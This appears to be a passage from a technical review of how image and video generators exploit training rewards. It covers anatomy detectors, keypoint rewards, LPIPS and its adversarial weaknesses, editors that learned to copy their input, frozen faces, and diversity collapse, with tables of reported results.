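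The detector agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, though agreement is low in both cases. When 16 new annotators marked the test pictures again, their artifact boxes matched the original ones with an F1 of 0.278. The detector scored 0.263 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.200. But the version of the detector that supplied the rewards recognised only 56% of artifact-free pictures, compared with 77% for the new annotators and 70% for a version from an earlier training stage.

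After 500 steps of training, FLUX.1-dev improved slightly on all five held-out metrics, by 2.4% on average. The trade-off between preference and realism is clearer on Qwen-Image. Flow-GRPO with UnifiedReward alone raised the preference score HPSv3 from 10.90 to 12.65, but a forensic program's estimate of the probability that the pictures were real photographs fell from 0.230 to 0.177. BoxFlow-GRPO raised HPSv3 less, to 11.05, but also raised the probability to 0.237. None of the five metrics counts malformed bodies, so the results do not show whether anatomy improved.

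### Why an extra finger can cost nothing

Anatomy does have a target if the developer fixes the pose in advance. Prospero, Kupyn and colleagues (2026), in *PoseDreamer*, use this approach to make pictures of people for training other software. They start from a three-dimensional body model and have a version of FLUX draw a person in the same pose. One program calculates where the body model's joints should appear in the picture, and another finds the joints in the picture the generator drew. The reward, object keypoint similarity (OKS), compares the two sets of points:

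OKS = (1/n) × Σ exp(−dᵢ² / (2 × s² × κᵢ²))

The sum covers the n visible keypoints. For keypoint i, dᵢ is the distance between the expected and detected positions, s is the size of the person in the picture, and κᵢ sets how much error is acceptable for that joint. A keypoint at the expected position contributes 1, and one far from it contributes almost 0.

The most common keypoint set has 17 points and ends at the wrists. If all 17 are visible and only one wrist is out of place, the scores would be as follows.

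| Picture | OKS |
|---|---|
| Normal hand, wrist in the right place | 1.000 |
| Hand with six fingers, wrist in the right place | 1.000 |
| Normal hand, wrist off by s × κ | 0.977 |
| Normal hand, wrist off by 2 × s × κ | 0.949 |

The reward adds up a term for each expected keypoint and has none for anything else, so it does not penalize a sixth finger. Adding keypoints for the fingers would help with bent or missing ones, but an extra finger could still go unnoticed. So could a third arm, provided the software finds the expected joints on the other two.

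Training can reinforce errors that OKS doesn't measure. For each pose and caption, Prospero and colleagues generated four pictures, ranked them by OKS and trained the generator with DPO on 40,000 of the resulting pairs. If a picture with six fingers has a more accurate wrist position than one with a normal hand, the generator is trained to prefer the picture with six fingers.

In practice the damage seems small. The average OKS rose from 0.874 to 0.927, and when Prospero and colleagues inspected 100 random pictures from the finished dataset, they found 3 hand artifacts and no face artifacts. They acknowledge the blind spot but attribute the three hand artifacts to known weaknesses of FLUX. That is plausible, but they give no comparable count from before training, and 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 8%. They also note that difficult poses, such as yoga positions,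 sometimes produced extra limbs that got past the final check, which also uses OKS.

### Pairs that differ only in a damaged body part

Ranking whole pictures does not isolate anatomy, because the pictures differ in many ways at once. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built pairs that differ almost only in anatomy. They took generated pictures of people whose anatomy human annotators had approved and made a damaged copy of each, either by repainting one region with a deliberate error or by altering the skeleton that guides the generator and regenerating the picture. Eleven annotators checked about 25,000 pairs and kept 10,652. The average LPIPS difference within a pair was 0.345 inside the damaged region and 0.011 outside it.

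The ASAP training method changes DPO in two ways. First, it weights errors inside the damaged region 11 times as heavily as errors elsewhere. Second, it limits the gap between the network's improvement on the preferred picture and its improvement on the rejected one. Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger gap, whereas ASAP penalises the squared difference between the gap and a small target (0.01 for FLUX.1-dev), so going beyond the target raises the loss.

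Li and colleagues tested the result on 500 prompts about people and used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each picture contained an obvious anatomical error. The figures below are for FLUX.1-dev. A dash marks comparisons that cover only anatomy.

| Training pairs and method | Pictures with errors | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.7% | 10.307 |
| Independent pictures ranked by a reward, DPO | 41.5% | – |
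| Real photographs and damaged copies, DPO | 35.6% | – |
| Generated pictures and damaged copies, DPO | 29.3% | 9.680 |
| The same, with extra weight on the damaged region | 28.3% | 9.717 |
| The same, with a limited gap | 33.7% | 10.355 |
| The same, with both changes (ASAP) | 28.9% | 10.360 |

The choice of pairs made the largest difference. With the same prompts, number of pairs and training settings, training on independently drawn pictures removed almost no errors, while training on damaged copies removed nearly a third. Limiting the gap provided most of the protection for general quality, probably because DPO's loss, as described earlier, can fall even when the network gets worse at both pictures.

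Plain DPO on these pairs lowered four of five general quality scores for FLUX.1-dev but none for SDXL, although Li and colleagues describe the decline as consistent. ASAP raised all five scores for SDXL and four for FLUX.1-dev, whose Aesthetic Score fell from 5.79 to 5.78.

Human raters confirmed the improvement in anatomy, finding errors in 45.2% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures of people before ASAP and 26.8% afterwards. For SDXL, the share fell only from 97.5% to 85.7%. Training on pairs cannot easily supply a skill that the base model mostly lacks, and Li and colleagues conclude that the method needs a minimally plausible body to start from.

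### Could a generator raise its score by hiding hands?

Apart from the blur in the DiffDoctor experiment, there is less evidence of generators exploiting anatomy rewards than text rewards. The obvious tricks would be to put hands in pockets, crop them out, draw simple fists or leave people out of the image, but none of these has been documented.

Detector-based rewards leave room for images that avoid faults by hiding body parts. DiffDoctor and BoxFlow-GRPO subtract something for each visible fault but add nothing for a correct hand, so a hidden hand scores the same as a perfect one and is much easier to draw. BoxFlow-GRPO can penalise a missing person if the prompt asked for one, but few prompts mention hands. A detector might also favour close-ups, much as OCR rewards favour large lettering, unless its training corrects for size. Wang and colleagues observed that small faces are more likely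 to contain artifacts than large ones, and they shrank clean training pictures so that small, correct details would be better represented.

Telling a judge to excuse hidden fingers avoids penalizing pictures that hide them for ordinary reasons, but it also lets a generator avoid penalties by hiding them. Li and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 Pro not to flag fingers concealed by a fist, an object or another body part, and to pass the picture when in doubt. They used this judge only to measure results, so their generator could not learn to exploit its leniency. Their preference pairs also do less to encourage hiding, because the preferred picture normally shows the same body part drawn correctly. Even so, the trained model sometimes drew plausible hands that made the wrong gesture, for instance when the prompt asked for someone counting to five. Li and colleagues attribute this to the base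 model's poor understanding of such prompts, but a generator that swapped difficult gestures for easier ones would produce similar pictures.

Some evidence from the successful DiffDoctor runs counts against hiding. Training hardly changed the layout of pictures made with the same prompt and random seed, and the examples show repaired hands in their original places.

Counting visible hands before and after training would show whether other generators are drawing hands better or just hiding them. Suppose 80 of 100 pictures show hands before training, and 30 of those are malformed. If training only makes the generator hide hands in half of the 80, about 15 malformed ones remain. The error rate per picture falls from 30% to 15%, but 37.5% of the visible hands are still malformed. The main results for DiffDoctor, BoxFlow-GRPO and ASAP do not include these counts.

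## What goes wrong when perceptual similarity is the target?

Unlike an anatomy reward, a similarity reward compares the output with a reference picture. To train a restoration program, developers damage clean photographs and use the originals as references. For enlargement, or super-resolution, they shrink the photographs instead. An image editor should match its input picture except where the instruction asks for a change, and a generator that preserves identity should put a person's face into new pictures or videos. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues lists editing, restoration and super-resolution among the tasks to which researchers have extended Flow-GRPO.

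How a similarity reward fails depends on how much of the reference the generator receives as input. A restoration model receives only part of the information and has to estimate the rest, and the estimate closest to the reference on average may not look like a real picture. An editing model receives the whole reference, so it can score well by copying it.

### How LPIPS measures difference

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, write the LPIPS formula as

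LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ 1/(Hₗ × Wₗ) × Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)‖²

An image-recognition network processes each picture in layers, and layer l has a grid of Hₗ × Wₗ positions. At each position (i, j), the network computes a list of numbers called features, which respond to things like edges and textures. The list for picture x, scaled so that its squares sum to 1, is x̂ᵢⱼ, and the scaled list for picture y is ŷᵢⱼ. To score the pair, the program subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each difference by that feature's weight in wₗ, and adds up the squares. It then averages these sums over all positions in each layer and adds the layer averages together. A score of 0 means that the scaled features match exactly.

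Suppose a position has only two features, weighted 1 and 0.5, with values (0.6, 0.8) in one picture and (0.8, 0.6) in the other. The weighted differences are −0.2 and 0.1, so this position contributes 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With equal weights of 1, it would contribute 0.08. The weights therefore determine which kinds of change count most.

These weights come from human judgments. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), the paper that introduced LPIPS, collected 484,000 judgments covering 425 kinds of distortion. In the main test, people saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. According to *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026), five people judged each example in the part of the data used for evaluation. In a second test, people saw an original and a distorted patch for one second each and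 said whether the two patches were the same.

As Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) describe in *R-LPIPS*, LPIPS computes the distance from the original to each of the two distorted patches, and a small extra network uses the two distances to predict how people voted. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. In tests by Kettunen and colleagues, two versions of LPIPS agreed with human choices 69% and 70% of the time, compared with 63% for direct pixel comparison and 74% for an average person.

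These judgments may not cover everything a reward should measure. A 1024 × 1024 pixel picture contains 256 such patches, and nobody rated whether a whole face still looked like the same person. People also chose the patch closer to the original, which is not always the more realistic one.

### Why the closest answer can look unreal

Suppose a restoration program has to fill in a pixel that was either black (0) or white (1), with both equally likely and no clue in the damaged picture. If the program outputs grey (0.5), the squared error is 0.25 in either case. If it outputs 0 or 1, the squared error is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 0.5. Grey therefore scores best, even though it never occurs in the originals. Over a whole picture, the same averaging turns hair or grass into a blur.

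The program could also sometimes answer grey and sometimes choose black or white at random. The last column below shows how often an ideal observer could tell whether a pixel is real or restored, if half of the pixels are real.

| Share of grey answers | Expected squared error | Observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 75% |
| 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

At an error of 0.5, the restored pixels have the same mixture of black and white as real ones, so the observer can only guess. Below 0.5, every reduction in error makes the restored pixels easier to tell apart from real ones.

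Blau and Michaeli (2018), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. What they call distortion is reference error in the terms used here. They measure realism by comparing the distribution of a program's outputs with the distribution of real pictures, and define

P(D) = the smallest possible difference between these distributions when the average reference error is at most D

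P(D) cannot rise as D grows, because a looser limit on the error still permits every method that a stricter one allows. For the usual measures of difference between distributions, the curve also never bulges upwards, because a program can switch at random between two methods, which gives an error between theirs and at least as much realism as the corresponding average of the two. A falling curve of this shape is steepest at the left, so, as *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* points out, a method whose error is already low must give up a lot of realism to reduce it slightly further.

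Under the theorem, only the best possible methods must trade accuracy for realism. A mediocre program can improve at both until it matches the best methods. There is also no tradeoff if the damaged picture contains enough information to recover the original perfectly.

### Does the tradeoff apply to LPIPS?

The theorem covers any measure of reference error, including LPIPS, but the severity of the conflict depends on the measure and the data. In the pixel example, every answer from 0 to 1 has an average absolute error of 0.5, so choosing black or white at random doesn't increase the error. The conflict returns if the pixel has a 60% chance of being white. A program then gets the lowest expected absolute error, 0.4, by always answering white, while a realistic program, which answers white 60% of the time, has an expected error of 0.48.

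In experiments, Blau and Michaeli found a milder conflict for distances between the features of VGG, an image-recognition network that some versions of LPIPS use. An LPIPS reward should therefore cause less blur than a reward for matching pixels. But *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) notes that training on neural-network-based losses still tends to produce artifacts, and uses the theorem to argue against the hope that a better similarity measure will eventually remove them. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the conflict in image compression, where file size also competes with accuracy and realism.

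A grey pixel has the lowest squared error on average, but squared error doesn't measure whether the output could be a real image. A developer who wants realism has to reward it separately and accept a somewhat higher error against the reference image.

### Fooling LPIPS with small changes

LPIPS distance can also fail to match how similar two pictures look. Kettunen and colleagues showed this with two attacks that used the LPIPS gradient to change pixels directly. In the first, they pushed a picture towards a completely different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The 30 attacked pictures were about 16 times as far from their originals in pixel distance as the noisy copies were, and some looked very different. In the second, they allowed only small pixel changes and made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. With the VGG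 version of LPIPS, the distance reached 3.1 times the average between unrelated pictures, although the change was hard to see.

A similarity reward is vulnerable mainly to the first attack, which would give a wrong picture a high score. The second attack gives a good picture too low a score, which matters for a reward only if such pictures occur without an attacker.

Kettunen and colleagues trace both attacks to LPIPS's very uneven sensitivity. In 64 × 64 pixel pictures, it reacted over 100 million times as strongly to some tiny changes as to others of the same size. A program searching for high scores can therefore alter a picture in many ways that barely affect its score.

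In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested whether invisible changes could reverse a similarity measure's ranking of two distorted patches. They selected 12,227 examples in which all five people had chosen the same patch as closer to the original, then altered that patch until the measure ranked the other one closer. One of their methods shifts each colour value up or down by the same tiny amount, using the gradient to set the direction, and increases the amount until the ranking flips. Every measure they tested was vulnerable, including older ones that use no neural network.

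Two of their other attacks are more relevant to training that uses only the score. One changes a single pixel and needs only the measure's output, not its gradient. The other slightly warps a picture to fool LPIPS, and some of the warped pictures also fooled measures whose inner workings the attack had not used. A second similarity measure may therefore share the weaknesses of the first, making it a less reliable check.

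These attacks search for the worst weaknesses in LPIPS, which a network trained on it in the ordinary way may not exploit. Kettunen and colleagues also trained networks to remove noise and to enlarge pictures fourfold, with LPIPS as the loss. On average, the results were only slightly worse than with their more robust measure. But with some network designs, training on LPIPS occasionally got stuck in what they call "strange local minima", which never happened with the robust measure.

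### More robust versions of LPIPS

The robust measure, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformation to both pictures before comparing them. It may shift, flip, darken or shrink them, or swap their colour channels. The distance is an average over many transformations, and a change that distorts the network's result under one of them rarely does so under all of them. Under the first attack, the pictures moved only 3 times as far as the noisy copies, instead of 16 times. Agreement with human choices stayed at 69%, and one evaluation with gradients took about 20% longer. For training, a single random transformation per step was generally enough.

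Ghazanfari and colleagues instead fitted the LPIPS weights on pictures that an attacker had altered. They tested the result on several groups of distortions, allowing the attacker to change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. For distortions made by neural networks, an attack lowered ordinary LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4%. The retrained version's agreement fell from 83.0% to 74.8%, so retraining prevented less than half of the loss.

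### Enlargement that scores better and looks worse

Enlarging a small photograph involves guessing detail that it doesn't contain, and many developers now use text-to-image generators for this. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a system uses CLIP-IQA, a program that rates a picture's quality without comparing it to a reference image, as its training reward. They used ReFL, the gradient method described earlier, to train three systems that enlarge photographs fourfold. They then evaluated the results with LPIPS and three other quality measures that weren't used in training. The table shows results for one system, DiT4SR, on one of the four test sets.

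| Measure | Before reward training | Trained on CLIP-IQA | Trained on FinPercep-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | 0.548 | 0.562 | 0.574 |
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 64.95 | 63.46 | 67.82 |
| MANIQA (higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.608 | 0.651 |
| LIQE (higher is better) | 3.964 | 3.812 | 4.187 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.365 | 0.378 | 0.342 |

Training on CLIP-IQA raised that score and worsened every other metric. This happened with all three systems on all four test sets, although LPIPS could be measured only on the two sets with reference pictures. The changes were modest, with LPIPS rising by 3% to 5%, but they were consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. The example pictures show local artifacts and a painted look. DPO and GRPO also lowered the held-out quality scores when they used CLIP-IQA, so the problem does not depend on access to its gradient.

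Liu and colleagues trace the problem to using one score for the whole picture, which barely changes when a small region is damaged. Their reward model, FinPercep-RM, adds a map that rates how defective each pixel looks. The model uses this map to calculate the overall score, so local damage can lower it. For training data, they made 30,000 pictures with defects in known places by pasting regions from enlarged pictures into the clean originals. The correct map for each one combines the difference in pixels with the difference in another network's features. The reward model also learned to rank the original above the patched picture, and the patched picture above the fully enlarged one.

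This reward improved all five measures at once, which the perception-distortion tradeoff allows when a system has not yet reached the curve. But the stricter reward was hard to learn from. Training DiT4SR on it from the start raised the MUSIQ score on another test set only from 71.83 to 71.98. Starting with plain CLIP-IQA and introducing the defect map in stages raised it to 73.46.

In a user study, people preferred the resulting pictures to those of the original DiT4SR in 79% of comparisons for realism and 77% for fidelity. The comparisons did not include the version trained on CLIP-IQA, so the evidence of reward hacking in that version comes from automatic measures and example pictures.

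### Editors that return the input unchanged

An image-editing model given a photograph and the instruction "make the car red" can match the photograph perfectly by doing nothing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, observed this in training. Their reward model gives each edited picture two scores, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Execution measures whether the editing model followed the instruction, and consistency measures whether everything else stayed the same. Their first reward was the plain average of the two.

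The editor, a version of Qwen-Image-Edit, learned to return pictures almost identical to the input. Zhao and colleagues explain that consistency was much easier to raise than execution. Raising the weight of execution to 0.6 helped but did not solve the problem. They then switched to a product:

execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

An invented example shows the difference between the three formulas.

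| Picture | Execution | Consistency | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Clumsy edit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Good edit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A good edit scores highest under every formula, but with equal weights, copying the original scores higher than a clumsy edit. If the editor rarely makes good edits of a difficult kind, most comparisons during training will favour leaving the picture unchanged, and eventually there may be no edits left to learn from. Multiplying the scores removes this incentive because an unchanged picture scores zero.

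The measured results, on a test called GEdit-Bench, show how complete the failure was. Scores run up to 10.

| Reward | Following the instruction | Picture quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reward training) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| Product | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

The editor that had almost stopped editing scored highest on picture quality, presumably because an untouched photograph has no editing flaws. A developer whose only held-out metric was picture quality would have concluded that training had gone well. All three runs used the same reward model, so the failure came from how the two scores were combined.

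### Products that match too well

A similar failure occurred in advertising pictures, where an image-editing model has to place a product in a new scene without altering its label. In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) trained a later version of Qwen-Image-Edit with Flow-GRPO. To compute one of the rewards, they cut out the product from the input and edited pictures, used a neural network to convert each cutout into a list of numbers, and compared the two lists. They expected the background not to affect this reward, since only the product was compared.

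When rewarded for perceptual similarity, the editor learned to reproduce the input picture. The table compares this reward with two others. One is EditReward, a general reward model for editing. The other, which Khanna and colleagues call cyclic consistency, uses a language model to describe the product in the edited picture and compares that description with the text from which the original product picture was made. They combine cyclic consistency with an OCR reward for the label.

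| Reward | Product similarity (DINO) | Product consistency | Aesthetics and instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 0.708 | 8.46 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
| Similarity of cutouts | 0.880 | 9.09 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| EditReward | 0.781 | 8.76 | 8.31 | 8.68 |
| Cyclic consistency | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

DINO is a different network from the one that supplied the reward, but it measures the same kind of similarity, so its score also rose when the editor copied. The last three columns are ratings by the language model GPT-5.1. The drop from 8.25 to 5.39 is the part of the exploit that was measured. Khanna and colleagues identified the copying by looking at pictures and do not report how often it happened.

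Cyclic consistency doesn't remove the incentive to copy, since an unchanged picture would also match the description. It may be safer because a description leaves out small differences in angle and lighting. Once the description matches, moving closer to the input doesn't increase the reward. EditReward, which does check whether the editor followed the instruction, did almost as well without any special measure of the product.

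### Judging what should have stayed the same

Even a well-designed formula depends on an accurate consistency score, which is hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues compared reward models with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, was off by an average of 0.72 points for execution and 0.91 for consistency. Their own much smaller model reduced these errors to 0.53 and 0.73. They built its training data by having a language model list every difference between the two pictures before assigning scores, because such models describe differences better than they judge them.

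Zhao and colleagues found that two general language models, used as judges, often overlooked minor changes and gave scores that were too high. These errors affected training. With the product formula and their own reward model, the editor's instruction score rose from 8.15 to 8.25. With the general models as judges, it fell to 8.04 and 7.94.

*PreserveReward* (November 2026) addresses the same difficulty with a reward model. It warns that a judge may miss damage to things that should have stayed the same, or penalise changes the user wanted. One of the two teachers that guide the model's training checks the number of objects, their positions and the layout across both complete pictures to determine whether a local change fits the instruction.

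### Faces that stop moving

Identity rewards usually compare the generated face with the reference face using a face-recognition network, which turns each face into a vector, or list of numbers. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. These networks should ignore expression and angle but do so imperfectly, so copying the reference face exactly is a safe way to score well.

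Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, measured how often this happened in video. They trained Wan 2.2, an open image-to-video generator, to keep small faces recognisable, passing the gradient of the face reward back through the last four denoising steps. They also used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the face in each video was unnaturally rigid compared with the first frame.

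| Version | Face similarity | Videos with rigid faces |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.578 | 7% |
| Full method | 0.694 | 10% |
| Without the face pool | 0.739 | 52% |
| Without the KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |

The two versions with the highest similarity produced stiff faces in more than half of the videos. In one example, a person's eyes stayed closed despite a prompt to open them. The similarity score could not reveal this stiffness because it compares each frame with the input picture, so it rises when the face stays frozen.

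The face pool changes the reward to a generated frame's average similarity to the faces in all frames of a real video of the same person, rather than its similarity to one face. This is the same as comparing the frame with the average of the pool's lists, each scaled to length 1. Every frame therefore still has a single target, but that target mixes many expressions and angles, so copying the first frame no longer gets the top score.

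The rates of stiff faces depend on one language model's yes-or-no answers. Ninety-six volunteers compared videos from the full method and the original generator. They preferred the full method for identity and saw little difference in motion or in how well the videos followed the prompt, which fits the small rise from 7% to 10%. The volunteers did not judge the two versions with high rates of stiff faces, but the gap between 10% and more than 50% is too large for a few wrong answers from the model to explain.

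### Suspected exploits

Other similarity rewards can clearly be exploited too, but the evidence does not come from training generators on them. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) tests identity by checking whether a search program can use a generated picture to find other pictures of the same individual. Generators that reproduced large parts of the reference picture got almost perfect scores, so a generator trained on this measure would probably learn to copy from the reference.

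*UMO* (2025) does train on such a score. Its simplest reward is the cosine similarity between the face in a generated picture and the face in one reference photograph, and the gradient passes directly into the generator. Among pictures of the same person, the one with the highest reward preserved identity better than the one with the lowest. This supports the reward as a measure of identity, but pasting in the reference face would also score highly. Shen and colleagues' results without the face pool suggest that the risk of such copying is real, although a still picture cannot freeze as a video can.

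A reward for something other than similarity can cause the opposite problem in editing, by pulling the picture away from the input. *RewardFlow* (2026), which applies rewards while generating a picture instead of during training, warns that strong guidance can change a person's identity or distort the layout. To prevent this, it pulls the predicted picture back towards the input at each step, with a force proportional to the distance between them. Too strong a pull would presumably produce unchanged pictures like those Zhao and colleagues observed.

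## Which other qualities get worse, and how is the damage detected?

A single held-out metric can miss even severe damage, as happened with the image editor that had almost stopped editing. Hong and colleagues trained one generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards separately and tracked the same eight measures in each run to see which got worse under each reward. Janus-Pro builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, so their results also show that reward hacking occurs outside diffusion and flow models.

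### One generator, four rewards

The first run used the preference reward HPS. The second used the object detector Grounding DINO, and the third used ORM, a language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the detector.

Each run mainly improved measures similar to its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or ORM raised those two scores but lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and the quality measure DeQA. Three broader measures, PickScore, UnifiedReward and a prompt-match score called VQAScore, did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier but more moderate gains. The HPS run's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned steps.

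Training with HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. The detector and ORM rewards led to bare scenes centred on the requested objects. Under all four rewards, some pictures had structural artifacts, such as duplicated limbs, fragmented objects and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues regard these artifacts as a failure common to all current rewards, but their evidence is mostly example pictures. Scores from a detector they built for such faults did not meaningfully improve during any of the runs. This is better evidence that training failed to remove artifacts than that training caused them.

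### Which scores notice a deformed object?

The full results of the test on 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures help explain why the artifacts survived. The last column counts a tie as half a correct choice.

| Measure | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
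| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Metrics with similar shares of correct choices can fail in different ways. When the object detector scored one picture higher, it was right in 46 of 59 cases, whereas HPS always scored one picture higher and was wrong almost half the time. MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score rated the flawed picture higher more often than chance would easily explain. Since MANIQA and DeQA are supposed to measure image quality, a developer who relies on them as held-out metrics could miss that a generator has started to deform objects.

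### A reward made from a yes-or-no question

ArtifactReward, the best performer, is a remedy that Hong and colleagues built themselves. They show a picture to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images, and ask whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. Instead of taking the answer at face value, a program reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and calculates

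R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the probabilities are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", with the rest going to other words, the reward is 0.75. Using probabilities makes the score continuous, so it can rank two pictures even when the model would answer "no" to both.

An automatic search found the wording of the question using only about 200 labelled pictures. It started with a plain question about unrealistic artifacts. In each round, a language model looked at pictures that the current wording misclassified, described what had gone wrong and proposed new wordings. The search kept the wordings that gave the highest probability to the correct labels. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

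For a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, ArtifactReward gave the clean picture 0.75 and the flawed one 0.27. HPS scored the flawed one slightly higher, and the detector and ORM each scored the two pictures equally. The overall figure of 0.80 may be somewhat too high, because Hong and colleagues do not state that the test pairs were separate from the pictures used in the search.

### Did training make the pictures less realistic?

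The results on WISE, a test whose prompts require some knowledge of the world, are more mixed than a pattern in which every reward made the pictures less realistic and ArtifactReward repaired them. For example, a prompt asking for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce a picture of mooncakes. The language model GPT-4o rates the pictures. Hong and colleagues tested two sizes of Janus-Pro, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

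| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reward training) | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |
| Detector | 0.4100 | 0.4395 | 0.5170 | 0.5435 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.5550 | 0.5065 | 0.6295 | 0.5465 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5060 | 0.5800 | 0.5975 |
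| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.5600 | 0.5095 | 0.6355 | 0.5840 |

HPS training raised the small model's realism score from 0.3550 to 0.4515, and the other rewards raised it too. On the large model, HPS training lowered the score from 0.5470 to 0.4745. One possible reason, which Hong and colleagues do not test, is that the small model drew more of the crude pictures that a preference reward can improve before it starts to favour gaudy colours. The choice of judge also matters. On EvalAlign, another test scored by a language model, HPS training slightly lowered both models' faithfulness scores, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the small one and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the large one.

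Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It lowered the aesthetic rating whenever HPS was part of the reward, but raised it at least slightly when the detector was the only other reward. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that the lost aesthetic points had come from exaggerated colour. But on a third test, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector lowered the large model's perceived quality from 0.4615 to 0.4558. The judges in all these tests are language models, as is the one inside ArtifactReward, and they may share blind spots that human raters would not have.

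### When all the pictures look alike

The measures so far don't compare pictures with one another, so they can't detect diversity collapse. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study the collapse that preference rewards cause, in which a generator settles on a narrow range of high-scoring faces, styles and lighting. They wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety, and built a separate measure for each kind.

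The face measure is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of portraits, computed with a face-recognition network. The layout measure uses a detector to find the requested objects in several pictures made from the same prompt, and equals 1 minus the average overlap of their boxes. The tonal measure is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the pictures.

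To measure style, a program finds the real painting most similar to each generated picture and counts how many different paintings are matched. It uses this count to estimate what share of the whole collection an unlimited number of generated pictures would match. It then divides that share by the same estimate for a set of real paintings.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, for 300 steps each.

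| Measure | Before training | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower means more variety) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Spread of tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Variety fell on every measure with both methods, and Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of its style coverage. Only the layout measure compares pictures made from the same prompt. The other measures use prompts that specify different faces, painting styles or lighting, so a low score on them also means the generator isn't following the prompt. That is arguably worse than a lack of variety between random seeds, because a user can't fix it by asking for something different.

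To prevent the collapse, Chen and colleagues correct the reward before training on it. They had noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt that HPS receives lowered its score for a glossy picture. Instead of choosing such words by hand, their method, D²-Align, learns a vector b that shifts HPS's numerical version of the prompt. If e₊ and e₋ are the prompt's numbers shifted by b in either direction and rescaled to length 1, the corrected reward compares the picture with

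e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

D²-Align first learns b with the generator fixed, then trains the generator with b fixed. Style coverage rose to 0.253, above the original generator's 0.179. But D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for the other methods, and less training usually means less damage.

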